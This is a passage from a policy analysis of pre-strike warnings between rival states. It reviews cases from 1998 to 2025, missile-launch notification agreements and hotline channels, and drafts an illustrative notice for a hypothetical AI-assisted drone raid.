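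Russia's Defence Ministry at first blamed the short notice. Its spokesman, Igor Konashenkov, told the state news agency TASS that Israel had called on the hotline less than a minute before the strike, too late to move the plane. An Israeli military source, quoted in Sputnik News' *IDF Source Claims Israel Warned Russia Much Earlier Than Minute Before Airstrike* (2018), insisted that the call came much earlier but didn't give a time.

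Five days after that first statement, the ministry published a fuller timeline that points to a different fault. According to The Jordan Times' *Russia 'misled' by Israel in plane downing over Syria* (2018), Konashenkov now said the call came at 18:39 GMT, one minute before the bombs fell. The Israeli officer had said the strikes would be in the "north of Syria", where the Il-20 was already flying. So the Russians ordered the plane back to its base near Latakia, in the west, where the attack was actually happening. At 18:59 an F-16 began manoeuvring near the Il-20 as it came in to land, and the Syrian crews fired.

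By Russia's account, the Il-20 was hit about twenty minutes after the warning. That might have been enough time to send it out to sea and save the crew, if the warning had given Russian controllers the correct location of the strike. With the wrong location, the crew could still have died even if the warning had come earlier. Israel denies this version. According to UPI, Israel says that the Il-20 was outside the area of the operation during the strike and that the Israeli jets were already back in Israeli airspace when the missile hit.

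Another problem was that the warning went to the Russians, while the Syrians were firing the missiles. Israel had no reason to tell Syria about an attack on Syria, so the Russians had to protect their plane from their own ally. According to DW's *Russia to supply Syria with S-300 missiles*, the Syrians' S-200 system, a Soviet design from the 1960s, could not distinguish friendly aircraft from hostile ones. Even if Israel's message had been perfect, the Russians would still have had to tell the Syrian battery that the large, slow aircraft was theirs.

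Putin called the loss a chain of tragic accidental circumstances, but Israel Hayom's *Russia blames Israel entirely for plane shot down over Syria* (2018) quotes his Defence Ministry as blaming the Israeli air force entirely. Molenda's *Russia to Deliver S-300 Systems to Syria After Air Accident* reports that a week after the shootdown, Russia announced it would give Syria the more modern S-300. Russia had cancelled that delivery earlier in the year after Israel objected. It also promised better equipment for Syria's air-defence command posts and electronic jamming against hostile aircraft over parts of the Mediterranean. The short notice protected the raid, but as a result Israel later had to fly against better defences.

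Konashenkov also complained about the arrangement as a whole. He said Russia had sent Israel 310 notifications and received 25, although Israel had carried out more than 200 strikes in Syria in the previous year and a half. Even if all 25 concerned strikes in that period, Israel gave no notice of at least seven in eight of its strikes. The Russians would have had little practice in acting on Israeli warnings.

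### Iran's warnings before hitting American bases

Iran has twice given advance notice before firing missiles at bases housing American troops. On 8 January 2020 it attacked the Ain al-Asad base in Iraq in revenge for the American killing of General Qassem Soleimani. According to the office of Iraq's prime minister, Adil Abdul-Mahdi, a spoken message from Iran arrived shortly after midnight. In it, Iran said that its response had begun or would begin soon and would hit only places where American troops were, but did not name the locations. The Pentagon put the launches at about 1:30 a.m. Iraqi time, so Iraq had at most an hour and a half of warning.

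Iran gave this warning to the host country, and it is unclear how much it helped the Americans, who had intelligence of their own. General Kenneth McKenzie, who commanded US forces in the region, later told CBS that he had moved about 1,000 troops and 50 aircraft off the base shortly before the attack. He had waited so that Iran would not see the empty base in that day's commercial satellite pictures. He believed that the Iranians had meant to kill Americans and destroy aircraft. If he was right, the common view of the attack as a deliberately harmless gesture overstates the warning's importance. Nobody died, but more than 100 American service members suffered brain injuries from the blasts.

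Iran's foreign minister announced that its response had "concluded", and Trump said that Iran appeared to be standing down. In the same few hours, an Iranian air-defence crew expecting an American counterattack mistook a Ukrainian airliner leaving Tehran for a cruise missile and shot it down, killing 176 people. Iran had warned its enemy but had not closed its own airspace to protect civilian flights.

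The second attack came on 23 June 2025, a day after American bombers struck three Iranian nuclear sites. Iran fired missiles at Al Udeid in Qatar, the largest American base in the Middle East. Trump wrote that Iran had fired 14 missiles and that defenders had shot down 13 and let one go because it was not heading anywhere dangerous. He thanked Iran for "early notice", which he said had made it possible to avoid deaths. Iranian and other officials cited in press reports said Iran had sent the notice some hours ahead, through Qatar and diplomatic channels. Neither Washington nor Tehran has published the message or the time it was sent.

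Qatar closed its airspace before the missiles arrived. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that most personnel had left the base and that about 44 soldiers stayed behind to operate its Patriot interceptors. He attributed these preparations to indications of an attack received that day, without distinguishing Iran's notice from American intelligence. The Pentagon later acknowledged that one missile had hit the base. Iran had given up nearly all the military effect of its attack, and Trump announced a ceasefire within hours.

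Iran's warning gave Trump something to thank it for in public, which made it easier for him to present the attack as the end of the matter. The warning may not have produced the ceasefire, though, because Trump wanted to stop too, and an Iranian attack that killed nobody would have suited him with or without a message.

### India's message to Pakistan, May 2025

India's attack on Pakistan in May 2025 is the only case here in which one nuclear-armed state struck another's territory. On 7 May, two weeks after gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-administered Kashmir, India struck nine sites in Pakistan and Pakistani-administered Kashmir that it described as terrorist camps. Its military briefers said the strikes took place between 1:05 and 1:30 a.m.

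A week later India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, said that India had sent Pakistan a message "at the start of the operation". He said India had told Pakistan that it was striking terrorist infrastructure and not the military, so Pakistan's forces could stand aside. Rahul Gandhi, the leader of the opposition, called this a crime and asked how many aircraft the air force had lost because of it. The foreign ministry replied that Jaishankar had meant the early phase after the operation began, not before it. In the parliamentary debate that July, Gandhi quoted the defence minister as saying that India had telephoned Pakistan at 1:35 a.m.

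If that time is right, this was a notification, not a pre-strike warning. India's director general of military operations, Lieutenant General Rajiv Ghai, said he had tried to explain the strikes to his Pakistani counterpart, who brusquely refused to talk and said a severe response was inevitable. Pakistan's air force was already fighting. Pakistan claimed to have shot down five Indian aircraft that night, and India's chief of defence staff later admitted losses without giving a number. An Indian naval attaché blamed the losses on orders not to attack Pakistan's military or its air defences, though his embassy said the press had taken him out of context.

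The call came after the bombs had fallen, so it is unlikely to have caused India's loss of those aircraft, whatever effect the orders had. It didn't lead to much restraint either. The fighting went on for four days, with strikes on air bases on both sides, before a ceasefire on 10 May.

The quarrel shows how much a message can hurt a government politically at home even when it does no military harm. Jaishankar presented the message as evidence of Indian restraint, and within days his ministry was explaining how late it had been sent. A future Indian government will remember that when it considers warning Pakistan earlier. Staying silent is also bad, as the two countries found in 2022, when an Indian BrahMos missile accidentally flew into Pakistan and India did not promptly say so.

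### Russia's notice before the Oreshnik launch, November 2024

On 21 November 2024 Russia fired a new intermediate-range ballistic missile, the Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. The missile can carry nuclear warheads, and American early-warning satellites would detect the launch but not whether it carried a nuclear warhead. A Pentagon spokeswoman, Sabrina Singh, said that Russia had notified the United States briefly beforehand through nuclear risk reduction channels, which connect permanently staffed centres in the two capitals. The Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said that the notice had gone out automatically 30 minutes before launch and that Russia had not been obliged to send it.

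Governments created advance notice of missile launches for tests. *Mitigating Miscalculation* (Alberque, Pomper and colleagues, 2026) traces the practice to agreements of the 1970s and a 1988 US-Soviet agreement on missile launches, and describes its purpose as showing that a launch is a test and not an attack. In November 2024 Russia gave such notice before attacking the Ukrainian city of Dnipro with a conventional missile. The notice served much the same purpose for the United States, because the greater fear was a nuclear strike.

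Russia lost almost nothing by giving notice. Ukraine had no defence that could reliably stop such a missile, and half an hour was too short to empty a factory that it did not know was the target. Putin said afterwards that Russia might warn civilians before using the missile again, since Ukraine could do nothing to counter it. He was boasting, but the reasoning is sound, because a state that expects its strike to get through whatever the target does has little to lose by warning. A state sending the forty slow drones in the depot raid would have a great deal to lose.

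### Whether Washington told Moscow or Beijing about Iran

The United States apparently gave Russia no specific warning before it bombed the Iranian nuclear sites on 22 June 2025. Peskov said the next day that Trump and Putin had discussed possible American involvement in general terms, but that Russia had received no detailed information in advance. Surprise mattered a great deal to the Americans, who had sent other bombers over the Pacific as decoys. They also had less reason than in Syria to fear that Russia would misread the strike, because the bombers did not approach Russia or, as far as anyone has said, a Russian garrison.

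Russia had several hundred people working at Iran's Bushehr nuclear power plant. A few days before the American raid, Putin said that Israel, which was already bombing Iran, had agreed to keep them safe. Like A's promise not to touch the radar, that assurance did not reveal the time or target of any strike.

It is unclear whether Washington told Beijing anything in 2025, or told either capital before the much larger attack of 28 February 2026. The uncertainty about 2026 is more serious because AI helped with targeting in that war.

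### The cases side by side

| Strike | Who warned whom | Lead time | Channel | What the sender said | What the recipient did | Cost to the sender |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Afghanistan, 1998 | US to Pakistan (bystander) | After launch, perhaps an hour before impact | A general at dinner | American missiles are crossing your airspace | Did not retaliate | Suspicion of a leak, probably not from the dinner |
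| Shayrat, 2017 | US to Russia (bystander) | One hour before impact, or two by Russian reports | Military deconfliction line | We will strike this base in an hour | Apparently moved its people; suspended the line | Possibly some Syrian aircraft |
| Latakia, 2018 | Israel to Russia (bystander) | One minute by Russia's account; Israel says much longer | Military hotline | Strikes in the "north of Syria", by Russia's account | Sent its plane towards the attack | None in the raid; better Syrian air defences later |
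| Ain al-Asad, 2020 | Iran to Iraq, the host of the US target | At most an hour and a half | Spoken message to the prime minister's office | We will hit only places with US troops | US forces had already moved many people, on their own intelligence | Unclear |
| Dnipro, 2024 | Russia to US (bystander) | 30 minutes before launch | Nuclear risk reduction centres | A missile launch is coming | No known military response | Almost none |
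| Pakistan, May 2025 | India to Pakistan (target) | None; about five minutes after the strikes, by the time given in parliament | Military operations chiefs | We struck terrorist sites, not your forces | Refused to talk and fought back | A political quarrel at home |
| Al Udeid, 2025 | Iran to US (target), reportedly via Qatar and diplomats | Reportedly hours | Diplomatic | Not public | Emptied most of the base and shot down 13 missiles | Nearly all of the attack's effect |

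The lead times are not quite comparable. Russia's warning came 30 minutes before the Oreshnik launch, and so perhaps 45 minutes before the warheads arrived, while the hour's warning the United States gave before the Shayrat strike probably began only as the missiles left the ships. An average of the lead times would therefore have no clear meaning.

There is no public sign in any of the seven cases that the recipient mistook the attack for the start of a nuclear one. But even if the seven were independent trials of the same thing, zero misreadings would be consistent, at the 95% confidence level, with a chance of misreading as high as 35% per strike. In the worked example, the depot raid was worth doing only if the chance of misreading after a warning was below 0.04%. Showing that from experience alone would take about 7,500 warned strikes with no misreadings. Seven cases are too few to supply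 the probabilities in the rule, though they can show how warnings go wrong.

These cases are also a skewed sample. Konashenkov counted 25 Israeli notices to Russia, and the only one whose contents became widely known was followed by the deaths of 15 Russians. Details of the 1998 dinner became public because a commission was investigating something else. Governments talk about a warning when they want credit for it or want to blame someone, so warnings that quietly worked or were quietly ignored may never become public.

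Nearly all of these states wanted to keep the fight small, so it is difficult to separate the effect of the warning from the effect of a limited attack. The United States gave clear notice before striking Shayrat and the conflict stayed contained, but it also fired at only one base, avoided the Russians there and then stopped. The case doesn't show whether the same warning would have worked before a month of bombing. McKenzie's view of Ain al-Asad suggests that outsiders may also misjudge what the state giving the warning wanted.

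The official accounts of the strikes of 1998, 2017 and 2018 do not mention AI, and neither do the statements about Ain al-Asad, the Oreshnik launch or Al Udeid. Peskov called the Oreshnik notice automatic, but a system can send a message automatically without using AI. The exception is India, where a general, Rajiv Kumar Sahni, said in October 2025 that the army had used AI software during the May operation, including to collate intelligence. He did not connect the software with the message to Pakistan.

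Some of these failures would also happen if either side used AI. A notice that gives the wrong place will mislead the receiver whether a person or a program chose the target, and a warning to Russia does not reach a Syrian missile crew. But these cases don't show whether a sender using AI could keep its promise about what it would strike. At Shayrat, the Americans could tell the Russians which base they would hit because each Tomahawk had a single assigned target, and nobody expected a missile to switch targets in flight.

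## Writing the notice: what it says and how early it is sent

No standard form for announcing an attack to a rival seems to be public, let alone one for an attack that uses AI. The closest model is a notice with much the same purpose, which nuclear-armed states send before they test a long-range missile.

### Missile launch notices since 1988

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the *Agreement on Notifications of Launches* (U.S. Department of State, 1988) on 31 May 1988. It requires each side to give the other at least 24 hours' notice before launching any intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile, with the planned date, launch area and impact area. The notice is valid for four days from the planned launch date. A side that postpones the launch within those four days, or cancels it, need not send another notice.

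Under the agreement, a notice gives the receiver enough information to recognise the missile on its screens, but very little else. For a submarine launch, the sender need only name the sea or bay, or a quadrant covering about a quarter of the ocean, so the notice does not reveal the submarine's position. The sender must give coordinates for the impact area but may make that area as large as it likes.

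Earlier agreements left gaps. A 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents covered only launches towards the other country. Under a 1972 agreement on incidents at sea, the two sides warn ships and aircraft away from a dangerous area, but they need not say what the danger is. President Reagan proposed in 1982 that the two sides announce every launch, and negotiators wrote this into the draft of START, a much larger treaty on strategic weapons. In May 1988 they made it a separate agreement. According to a White House statement kept by the Reagan Library (1988), the Soviets accepted the idea on a Sunday and handed over a draft very like the American one. The foreign ministers signed the agreement that Tuesday.

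The *Agreement on Reciprocal Advance Notification of Major Strategic Exercises*, which the U.S. Department of Defense publishes, followed in September 1989. Each side must give at least 14 days' notice of one major heavy-bomber exercise every calendar year. Other states later wrote their own versions of the launch agreement.

| Arrangement | What it covers | Minimum notice | Valid for | Main contents |
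|---|---|---|---|---|
| US-Soviet, 1988 | All launches of intercontinental and submarine-launched ballistic missiles | 24 hours | 4 days | Date, launch area, impact area |
| US-Soviet, 1989 | One major exercise with heavy bombers a year | 14 days | Not specified | Start of the exercise |
| Hague Code, 2002 | Ballistic missiles and space rockets | None fixed | Window chosen by the sender | Class, window, launch area, direction |
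| India-Pakistan, 2005 | Tests of surface-to-surface ballistic missiles | 72 hours before the window opens | 5 days | Launch window |
| Russia-China, 2009 | Space rockets, and missiles with a range over 2,000 km fired in listed directions | 24 hours | 14 days | Class, launch area, date, time, impact area |

India and Pakistan are neighbours, so they also agreed on where test missiles may go. A missile may not cross the border or the Line of Control in Kashmir, fly within 40 kilometres of either, or land within 75 kilometres of either. Alberque and colleagues point out two loopholes. The agreement leaves out cruise missiles, the type India accidentally fired into Pakistan in 2022. It also allows several launches in one window, so one side could hide a surprise attack among the tests. Each side has complained that the other failed to announce some launches.

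Russia wanted an agreement with China because most Chinese tests of intercontinental missiles fly north or north-east, towards Russia. The 2009 agreement therefore covers each side's launches in the directions that worry the other. Each side must also send a second notice within 48 hours after the launch. However, each may now leave two launches a year unannounced. This protects some secrets, but a radar crew that sees an unannounced missile can't know whether it is one of the two.

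The Hague Code is a voluntary code against the spread of ballistic missiles. It has 145 participating countries, not including China, Pakistan, North Korea or Iran. Russia began sending notices under the code in 2004 and stopped in 2008, complaining that the United States and others were not doing the same, according to The Moscow Times' *US agrees to announce missile launches*. The United States agreed in 2010 to announce most of its launches.

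China has no agreement with the United States to give notice of missile launches. On 25 September 2024 it fired an intercontinental missile more than 11,000 kilometres into the Pacific, its first such test there since 1980. It notified "relevant countries" beforehand, reportedly the United States, Australia, France, Japan and New Zealand. Alberque and colleagues took this as a hopeful sign in May 2026, but China's next notice was less encouraging.

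On 6 July 2026 China launched a missile from a submarine into the South Pacific. A US State Department spokesperson complained that the notice had come only hours ahead and lacked key details (Frontado, 2026, *US says China gave only hours' warning before Pacific submarine missile launch*). Papua New Guinea's foreign minister heard about the test in a personal call from the Chinese ambassador (Geo News, 2026, *China says successfully conducted test missile launch in Pacific Ocean*). China answered that it had informed the relevant countries in advance and was not targeting anyone (Khaliq and Gokce, 2026, *China 'successfully' tests strategic missile from submarine over Pacific Ocean*). Both accounts can be true, because without an agreed minimum, a few hours' notice still counts as "in advance".

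That August, 41 governments asked every country that launches such missiles to give at least 24 hours' notice, with the same four details as the Hague Code (Finnish Foreign Ministry, *Joint Statement on Notifications of Ballistic Missile Launches*, 2026). China and Russia did not join the appeal. The United States had also proposed launch notices among the five nuclear powers that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises. As of May 2026 the five had not reached consensus, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026).

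### Why the plans of 2000 never ran

The 1988 agreement did not cover the Norwegian research rocket that alarmed Russian crews in 1995. The scare increased American and Russian interest in a more ambitious system, and in 2000 the two countries signed two documents to create one.

The first agreement, in June, was to set up a Joint Data Exchange Center in Moscow. Sixteen Americans and 19 Russians would staff it around the clock, with 62 more Russians in support. They would share what each side's early-warning systems had detected, including the time and place of each launch, the class of missile, its direction and where it would land. They would start with the longest-range missiles and add shorter-range ones later. A Russian officer who didn't understand a missile track could have asked an American in the same building about it.

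The second document, in December, covered space rockets and any ballistic missile that flew farther and rose higher than 500 kilometres. It required one notice between 24 hours and 30 days before the launch window and another within 48 hours after the launch.

Neither system ever operated. The Bush administration, which took office in 2001, cared more about missile defence, and the two sides could not agree on funding, liability and taxes. Russia then refused to start the new notices while the United States and NATO kept building missile defences in Europe. Talks continued under President Obama, but the two sides gave up after Russia violated a treaty on intermediate-range missiles.

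The 1988 agreement needed no new building or joint staff, and the notices went through a link that the two countries were already setting up. It has also outlasted other arms control treaties between them. In 2023, Russia stopped exchanging data and notifications under New START, the last treaty limiting the two countries' strategic weapons. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* recounts that treaty's expiry on 5 February 2026. Russia says it kept sending the 1988 notices after 2023, and the Congressional Research Service reported in November 2026 that Russian officials still affirmed their commitment to them. Because the notices are confidential, outsiders have to infer compliance mostly from the absence of complaints by either side.

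Alberque and colleagues, writing for Pacific Forum, a research institute in Hawaii, conclude from this history that modest, clearly defined agreements last if they address a real security concern. Broad and intrusive ones often fail, and agreements between two countries have done better than those among many. The researchers also think it helps if both sides prefer predictability to secrecy and want to watch for missiles coming from the other's direction.

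The history fits this conclusion, but the study covers only three two-country launch agreements between nuclear rivals, and India and Pakistan have followed theirs inconsistently. An agreement can also last without preventing anything. Gottemoeller and Zhukov (2023), in *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers*, argue that the centres which carry the 1988 notices have reduced the risk of misunderstanding, but admit that there is little public evidence of cause and effect. Still, it makes practical sense for A and B to keep the notice short, use the same few fields every time, and send it over a link that already works.

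### Tests have little to hide

A state loses almost nothing by announcing a missile test. Its rival may send ships and aircraft to watch, which may be one reason China has avoided an agreement with Washington, but the test still goes ahead. An exercise is even easier to announce because the state often wants its rival to see it.

An attack is different, because the target can use the notice to spoil it. A day's warning of the depot raid would almost certainly let the target do so. The Oreshnik notice was an exception, since Russia expected the missile to get through despite the notice.

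A four-day window would also be of little use to B's radar crews, who would have to either treat every group of drones near the coast as harmless for that long or ignore the notice. A ballistic missile follows a largely predictable path once its engines burn out, while a drone can turn around, lose its radio link or head for something else. A notice for an AI-enabled operation therefore needs fields that the launch agreements lack: whether a human approved the attack, whether anyone can recall it, and what the machines do if they lose contact. No government is known to have tried these fields, so the case for them rests on reasoning.

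### Where, when and with what

The first field is the place. B's crews use it to identify which objects on their screens the notice covers, and they can check it as the drones arrive. The depot's defenders can also use it to work out where to look. A could hide the depot inside a larger area, but B's radar is only nine kilometres away, so any circle centred on the depot with a larger radius than that would include the radar. B would then receive a warning of an attack on an area that contains its radar, the outcome A most wants to avoid.

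A sixty-kilometre strip of coast that excludes the area around the radar would work better. The strip probably contains several plausible targets, and A can still give exact coordinates for its edges. Exact coordinates matter because a vague phrase can do harm, as "north of Syria" did in Russia's account of the Latakia strike.

The time window should open when B's radar can first see the drones and close about an hour later. B can check the time as easily as the place, but the time is probably the detail that gives away the most, because the defenders can keep every gun manned for an hour but not for four days. The notice should use Coordinated Universal Time, as the 1989 agreement does, so that B doesn't have to guess which time zone A meant. If A runs late, it has to send a correction, since a swarm that appears half an hour after the window closes will look like a different attack.

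Planning software can make the notice false by changing the raid after A has sent it. For example, the software might find a gap in B's air patrols at midnight and move the raid to fit, which may improve the plan. After sending the notice, A's officers must therefore lock the time and area in the software, or at least require their approval before it changes either.

The nearest precedent for stating the kind of force is a 1996 agreement between India and China, under which each tells the other in advance the type, number, altitude, time and area of military flights within ten kilometres of their disputed frontier. A could write "up to forty uncrewed aircraft with conventional explosives". B's radar can count the drones and show from their speed that they are not ballistic missiles, but it can't detect what they carry. The number helps B's defenders decide how many interceptors to prepare.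 "Up to" hides the exact figure, but the total must include decoys, since B's radar may count those too. A should leave out the model of drone, because B could use it to look up the range and perhaps the radio frequencies.

### What the attack will leave alone

On 11 September 2001 the United States put its forces on high alert and needed to tell Moscow why. Gottemoeller and Zhukov quote the message that Richard Armitage, the deputy secretary of state, sent through the risk reduction centres. In two sentences, he gave the new alert level, added "This is not directed at Russia" and attributed the alert to the emergency.

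A can't copy that message, because its attack *is* directed at B, so it has to say which parts of B's forces are safe. The most useful promise is one that B can watch A keep, such as "no aircraft will come within six kilometres of the radar". A drone flying at 180 kilometres an hour is two minutes from the radar when it crosses that line, so B's officers would know that something had gone wrong but have hardly any time to respond.

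The promise also helps B's gunners, who learn that no drones should come through the circle and can move elsewhere. A longer list of protected sites would give away more, because it would show B which of its nuclear sites A had found. B might also assume that any site missing from the list was a target. A should name the radar, which is no secret, and cover everything else with a general phrase such as "your nuclear forces and their command links". Even then, A can vouch only for what it intends to attack, because, as Jiang's work on scattered command networks suggests, it may not know everything those links run through.

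Writing this line may also force A to change its plan. A's software lists the radar as off-limits, but this may only stop the software from choosing the radar as a target. The list may not prevent a route that passes close to the radar, or jamming that blinds it. In the invented raid, the drones' path leads towards the radar, so A has to change the route before it can honestly send the notice.

### Who approved the attack and who can stop it

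A can include a line about human approval to assure B that it isn't facing a machine outside human control. The line reveals almost nothing of military value. B can't check it, but one reason to take it seriously is that it makes it harder for A to blame the software later. In 2024 the United States and China affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, but that statement doesn't cover conventional attacks. The Congressional Research Service says it is unclear whether the two countries have acted on it since.

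It is more informative to state what the machines may do, as in "An officer approved this target, and the aircraft cannot choose another," than to write "a human approved this operation." The second wording could describe an officer who studied the target for a day or one who approved a whole list in a minute. A should write that the aircraft cannot choose another target only if this is true of the drones' software as well as of the plan.

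If the notice says that the drones can be recalled, B knows that it still has time to ask a question and that A can act on the answer. But B also learns that the drones receive a radio signal, which it may try to jam or imitate. If A gives the last moment for recall, B learns roughly when the drones are committed to the attack. B could ask A to turn one drone around as proof, but that would show only that A can recall one drone. B also has a reason to feign alarm, since a recall would save the depot. A therefore has to decide beforehand what would justify a recall, and a drone inside the six-kilometre circle is an obvious choice.

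The most awkward field is the one that describes what the drones do when they lose contact. B will probably jam them, so it has reason to worry about where a jammed drone goes. But if A writes that jammed drones will ditch in the sea, it tells B how to defeat the raid. A can avoid this by saying only what the drones will *not* do: "An aircraft that loses contact will not approach the radar or choose another target." B can check this only by jamming a drone and watching it. Before making the promise, A needs to have run the same test on its own drones, blocking their navigation signals as well as their radio link. If the notice goes to a bystander that won't jam the drones or tell the target, A can safely give the whole procedure.

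A loses very little by including the last field, whom to call, and B can check it before the raid by calling. The contact reassures B only if the person who answers knows the plan and can order a recall. A press officer or a diplomat who has to call the operations room first would use up the two minutes.

### An invented notice for the depot raid

Both versions below are illustrations. No government has sent or endorsed them. The full version puts all eight fields into about 120 words.

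> **Full version (illustration).** To the duty officer, B's General Staff. Sent 20:20 UTC. Between 22:00 and 23:00 UTC tonight, up to forty uncrewed aircraft will make a limited attack with conventional explosives inside the coastal strip whose corner coordinates follow. This operation includes no missiles. We are not attacking your early-warning radars, your nuclear forces or their command links. No aircraft will come within six kilometres of the radar on this coast. An officer approved this target, and the aircraft cannot choose another. We can recall the aircraft until ten minutes before impact. An aircraft that loses contact will not approach the radar. If you see anything that does not match this notice, call our operations duty officer on the military line. That officer can order a recall.

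> **Minimal version (illustration).** Sent 20:20 UTC. Between 22:00 and 23:00 UTC tonight, uncrewed aircraft with conventional explosives will operate over your coast. This operation includes no missiles. We are not attacking your nuclear forces or early-warning radars, and no aircraft will come within six kilometres of the radar on this coast. The operations duty officer will answer questions on the military line.

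The minimal version leaves out the number of drones, the edges of the strip, and the lines on approval, recall and lost contact. It keeps the promise about the radar, because that is what B's crews most need to know and can see for themselves. The full version suits a discreet bystander, but B owns the depot, so A would probably send B the minimal one. A should use the same version for every raid. If a later notice dropped the line on recall, B would reasonably suspect that A could no longer call the drones back.

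Both versions go out 100 minutes before the window opens. Using the earlier figures, sending the short version at 21:45, as A's commanders may want, would leave a risk that far outweighs the raid's value to A. If A wants to protect the raid, it should remove details from the notice before shortening the lead time.

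## Sending the notice: hotlines and other channels

A sends its notice at 20:20, and the drones should appear on B's radar at 22:00. In those hundred minutes, the notice has to get from A's operations room to a radar crew on B's coast. A could send it through the two presidents, a permanently staffed message centre, the defence ministries, the field commanders or a third government. The signal travels quickly through any of these channels, and the delay comes from the people who have to approve, translate and forward the message.

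### Five routes

The first hotline, between Washington and Moscow, grew out of disarmament proposals that both governments made at the United Nations in 1961 and 1962. After the Cuban missile crisis, they took up the idea in bilateral talks and reached an agreement in June 1963, as Alberque and colleagues recount. The first version used a telegraph rather than a telephone so that each side could read a message carefully before answering. The two governments modernised the equipment in 1971, 1984 and 1988. Freeman and McFarland (2026), in *Seatbelts for Speeders*, count dozens of uses during the Cold War.

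A leaders' line suits a question that only a leader can answer, such as whether the war is about to widen. It is a poor way to reach a radar crew, because B's president would have to read a notice about forty drones and pass it down through several headquarters.

The launch notices go through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which Washington and Moscow designed for routine messages. Two US senators, Sam Nunn and John Warner, had wanted centres where officials would also discuss nuclear doctrine, but the agreement of September 1987 provided only for exchanging information. The American centre is in the State Department and the Russian one is in the Defence Ministry. Gottemoeller and Zhukov write that the American centre's staff keep watch around the clock, translate each incoming message immediately and send it to the agencies concerned. Staff at both ends test the line every two hours.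 Most messages follow a format that negotiators agreed in advance, so senior officials don't have to approve each exchange.

This suits a short notice with fixed fields, such as A's. The centres can also send messages that no treaty requires, as when Armitage used one on 11 September 2001, but they seldom do. In 2022 the American centre exchanged more than 2,000 notifications under New START and only 12 service and miscellaneous messages. The New START notifications have since stopped, so the two staffs now get much less practice.

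Defence ministers and chiefs of staff can talk over a telephone link between their ministries. The United States and China agreed on one in 2008 and added video in 2015. According to Fortune's *U.S. military called China on a crisis hotline* (2023), one capital asks for a call, the other has 48 hours or more to respond, and the officials then join an encrypted line. They may talk sooner if both want to. Such a link can help to settle a dispute after an incident, but if B took its full 48 hours, the depot raid would be over well before the call.

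Lines between commanders are usually the most direct. The officer who answers commands aircraft and radars, or sits near someone who does, and can immediately use the times, places and altitudes in a notice. The US-Russian line over Syria worked at this level. But a commander can't speak for his president, and the rival's regional air commander may have no authority over early-warning radars, which often belong to a separate strategic force.

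A third government can carry the message when the two sides have no hotline or refuse to use it, as Qatar reportedly did for Iran in 2025. Using an intermediary involves more officials, perhaps another translation, and some doubt about who is speaking. In October 1950, China used India's ambassador in Beijing to warn that it would fight if American troops crossed the 38th parallel in Korea. American officials discounted the warning. Freeman and McFarland fault the United States for never asking China whether to take it seriously.

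### From A's operations room to B's radar

No government seems to have published how long each stage of delivering such a warning takes. The delays below are for A's notice, sent through message centres like the American and Russian ones.

| Step | Delay | Sourced or assumed |
|---|---|---|
| A's commander drafts the notice, and someone who knows the secret plans checks it | 30 minutes | Assumed |
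| A's leaders approve it | 30 minutes | Assumed |
| A's centre puts it into the agreed format | 5 minutes | Assumed |
| The link carries it (20:20) | 1 minute | Partly sourced: Gottemoeller and Zhukov call the exchange virtually real-time |
| B's centre checks the origin and translates | 10 minutes | Assumed; the American centre translates "immediately" but gives no figure |
| B's general staff decides whom to tell | 15 minutes | Assumed |
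| The early-warning command passes it to the radar site | 5 minutes | Assumed |
| The shift leader reads it and briefs the crew | 5 minutes | Assumed |

With these figures A has to start on the notice at 19:15, and the crew hear of the raid at 20:56.

The delays that officials have described arose mostly because nobody with authority was ready to talk. After an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided in 2001, China's Foreign Ministry took 12 hours to answer the US ambassador's call. In March 2009, Chinese vessels surrounded an American surveillance ship in the South China Sea. Kristen Gunness, then a Pentagon adviser, told reporters that the call to Beijing went unanswered and that officials spoke roughly 24 hours later. A written notice should be quicker because it needs only someone willing to forward it. Fifteen minutes at B's general staff is still optimistic unless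 B's officers have decided beforehand what to do with such a message.

The earlier lead-time formula assumed that a warning starts to calm B as soon as A sends it. If the message takes d hours to reach the crew, the chance of misreading stays at q until then, and the best lead time becomes

t = (ln(mqH/kV) + md) / (m − k)

B owns the depot, so k is 1 per hour. If the notice takes 36 minutes to arrive, the best lead time rises from 1.7 hours to 2.6. The lead time grows by more than the delay because the depot's staff do most of their damage to the plan early on, so each further minute of notice harms A less than the one before.

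If A keeps to 100 minutes, its expected loss from the remaining risk of misreading is 0.41V, while the raid is worth only 0.19V after allowing for the chance that B spoils it, so A should cancel. Sending the notice at about 19:25 would make the raid barely worth flying, with a net gain of 0.05V. Keeping the 100-minute notice but cutting the notice's journey to ten minutes would gain 0.08V. On these invented figures, a faster route is worth slightly more to A than an earlier warning.

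### The Norwegian rocket of 1995

On 21 December 1994 Norway's Foreign Ministry wrote to the embassies in Oslo about three research rockets due to launch from Andøya, in the far north. The letter gave the launch period (15 January to 10 February), the hours of the day when launches could take place and the areas where each stage would fall, and said that no reply was necessary. It named the largest rocket, a four-stage Black Brant XII, but did not mention that it was bigger than any rocket previously launched from Andøya.

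The Black Brant took off on 25 January. According to the Jamestown Foundation, a US research institute, Russian radar detected it and computers identified it as a combat missile, perhaps a Trident from an American submarine. The radar crews had not heard about the launch. Gottemoeller and Zhukov write that the notice reached Russia's Foreign Ministry but, for unknown reasons, not the Defence Ministry. They think the Russian risk reduction centre would have delivered it, which is plausible because the centre is part of the Defence Ministry.

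But somebody in the military may have seen the letter and dismissed it as routine, since Andøya had already launched more than 600 rockets, all of them smaller. In that case a better channel would have made little difference, and a sentence about the rocket's size might have helped more. Norway had not asked for a reply, so nobody in Oslo could tell that the warning had failed.

Accounts differ widely on how close the alarm came to a nuclear decision. President Yeltsin said he had used his "black suitcase" for the first time and followed the rocket's path with his generals. The US military's European Command (EUCOM) relays reports that Yeltsin had ten minutes from detection to decide, and says that Russian submarine commanders received orders to prepare for retaliation. *Taking Nuclear Weapons off Hair-Trigger Alert* (Blair, Feiveson and von Hippel, 1997) presents a minute-by-minute "timeline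 for a catastrophe" based on the incident and labels it an extrapolation.

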